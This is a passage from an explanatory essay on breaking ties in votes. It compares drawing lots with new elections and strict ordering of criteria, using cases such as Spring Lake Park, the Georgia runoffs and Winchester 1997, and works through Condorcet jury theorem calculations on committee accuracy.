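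In elections the puzzle has a partial answer, because breaking ties by a fixed order is equivalent to giving a bonus of less than one vote. A supporter of the French rule could say that age matters, but less than one citizen's vote. This position is coherent, though it still needs an argument that age matters at all. Drawing lots needs no such argument, because nobody claims that the winner deserved to win.

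Consulting some factors only in a tie also has practical advantages. *If the Text Is Clear* (Samaha, 2018) studies courts that consider sources such as legislative history only if a statute's wording is unclear. Ignoring these sources when the wording is clear can waste useful information, but it saves effort and makes a decisive result more likely.

A small calculation shows the point about decisiveness. Suppose two independent criteria each favour option a 40% of the time, favour option b 40% of the time and rank them level the other 20%.

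| How the criteria are used | Chance that a and b remain tied |
|---|---|
| First criterion only | 20% |
| Both added together with equal weight | 36% |
| Second criterion only if the first is level | 4% |

Adding the two criteria together produces more ties than using one alone, because they point in opposite directions 32% of the time and cancel out. Applying them in strict order leaves a tie only when both are level.

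The order works only if people judge the first criterion without considering the second. Samaha tested this by giving made-up cases to about a hundred appellate judges. In a trade-name case, there was little evidence that legislative history improperly influenced them. In an election-law case, a government agency's position did influence judges who should have set it aside. Election officials face the same temptation when they know who will win if they declare a tie.

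Avoiding ties is often better still, because the fewer there are, the less it matters how a group breaks them. Samaha treats preventing ties as an alternative to designing a good tie-breaker. For yes-or-no questions, an odd number of voters prevents ties as long as nobody is absent or abstains.

More precise scoring can also prevent ties, but sometimes the resulting choice is still arbitrary. Suppose a panel grades job applicants from 1 to 100 instead of from 1 to 5. If its members can't reliably tell a 71 from a 72, choosing the applicant with the 72 is effectively a lottery. Unlike in an open draw, nobody can check that the applicants had equal chances.

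### A lot or a new election

The tied candidates in Spring Lake Park complained about how the city ran its draw, and Roth also told Sanders that lawmakers should reconsider whether a lot is the best method. Fourteen states already hold a new election for tied legislative seats, and asking voters again seems the natural way to settle their disagreement.

The law professor Pamela Karlan thinks drawing lots is probably fairer than holding a new election. In the report on Election Law Blog, she points out that a new election costs money, burdens voters and will probably have a smaller electorate, including some people who may not have voted the first time. Samuel Issacharoff, also a law professor, says in the same report that turnout falls sharply in runoffs and that this tends to help the wealthier candidate.

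How far turnout falls in a second vote depends on the stakes. Georgia's Senate election of November 2008 drew about 3.75 million votes, and the runoff four weeks later drew 2.14 million. The Republican's lead grew from 3 percentage points to 15. Turnout fell much less in Georgia's runoffs of January 2021, which decided control of the Senate. The contest between Jon Ossoff and David Perdue drew 4.95 million votes in November 2020 and 4.48 million in the runoff. A second vote for a village council is more likely to resemble the 2008 runoff than the 2021 one.

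A smaller turnout makes a rerun more like a lottery than it looks. Suppose all 2,802 people who voted for Nelson or Roth kept their opinions, and each came back with probability 0.6, independently. The expected margin would be zero, with a standard deviation of

√(2,802 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 26 votes.

Each candidate would have an even chance, as in a random draw, and the winner would lead by about 21 votes on average. The result would look like a decision by the voters, although nobody had changed their mind. If 62% of one candidate's supporters returned and 58% of the other's, the first candidate would have an expected lead of 56 votes and would win about 98% of the time. A modest advantage in money or organisation can therefore decide a rerun, but it has no effect on a draw.

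A rerun has an advantage when it brings in new information. In Spring Lake Park, 13 people wrote in other names. If they had to choose between Nelson and Roth, their preferences would be a much better reason to elect one of them than drawing a canister from a bag. Instant-runoff voting would have collected these preferences in the first election.

Voters may also learn things between the two elections that don't bear on the candidates' merits. In the May 1997 British general election, a Liberal Democrat won the seat of Winchester by two votes. The defeated Conservative went to court, and the judges ordered a new election because officials had wrongly excluded some ballots. Turnout in November was about ten percentage points lower, and the Liberal Democrat won by 21,556 votes. Many voters seem to have punished the Conservative for making them vote again.

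Until a rerun is held, the office is either vacant or still held by the incumbent, so a rerun can also favour the incumbent for a few months. Drawing lots seems better for a small office. A rerun is easier to defend for a governor or a president, because the cost per voter is similar but much more depends on the result, turnout is likely to hold up, and half the voters would find it harder to accept losing by a coin toss. This holds only if the law provides for the rerun beforehand and says what happens if it ties.

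### Does a coin cost accuracy?

In the cases so far, voters want different things. Sometimes they share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it, as when a committee looks for the applicant who will do the job best. One option is then correct, and tossing a coin seems like giving up on finding it.

Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With four voters, at least three are right with probability 0.475, and they split 2–2 with probability 0.346. Breaking those ties with a fair coin gives the right answer half the time, which adds 0.173 and brings the total to 0.648 again.

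The two figures are equal because breaking ties with a coin has the same effect as removing one of the four voters at random and letting the other three decide. After a 4–0 or 3–1 vote, the removal can't change the winner. After a 2–2 vote, the removed voter is equally likely to come from either side, and the other side wins 2–1. The same argument works for any even number of voters, so 2k voters with a coin are exactly as accurate as 2k − 1 voters without one.

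| Voters | Chance of the right result |
|---|---|
| 1, or 2 with a coin | 60.0% |
| 3, or 4 with a coin | 64.8% |
| 5, or 6 with a coin | 68.3% |
| 7, or 8 with a coin | 71.0% |
| 9, or 10 with a coin | 73.3% |

If each voter is right with probability p, going from 2k − 1 voters to 2k + 1 changes the group's accuracy by

(2p − 1) × C(2k − 1, k) × (p(1 − p))ᵏ,

where C(2k − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 2k − 1. The change is positive if p is above one half, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, accuracy approaches zero. This is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who also gave his name to the cycles.

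With a coin, the fourth voter thus adds no accuracy, but giving a voting chair the casting vote does no better. The chair is on the right side of half the 2–2 splits, so the committee is again right 64.8% of the time. A fifth opinion from an outsider who is also right 60% of the time raises the figure to 68.3%. So does a default that is right 60% of the time, such as keeping an arrangement that has usually worked. This gives some support to appeal courts that let the earlier ruling stand after a tie. With eight judges, each right 60% of the time, a coin gives 71.0%, while deferring to an equally reliable lower court gives 73.3% if its errors are independent of theirs.

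Breaking a tie by coin toss loses accuracy when some voters are better judges than others. Suppose one member of a four-person committee is right 80% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time, and the vote splits 2–2. If the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand, the side with the better judge is right with probability 8/11, or about 73%. A committee that can identify its best judge should give that person the casting vote.

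These calculations also assume that voters make their mistakes independently, but real voters often rely on the same sources. Suppose that half the time everybody follows one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. Three voters are then right 62.4% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 80%. Four voters with a coin are still right as often as three without one, because the argument about removing a voter at random holds even without independence, as long as it makes no difference on average which voter leaves.

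The model fits committees much better than towns. If 2,802 voters were each independently right 60% of the time, the chance of a 1,401–1,401 tie would be about two in a billion billion billion. When a town does tie, its voters probably want different things or can barely do better than chance at picking the better candidate. Either way, deciding by lot gives up very little accuracy.
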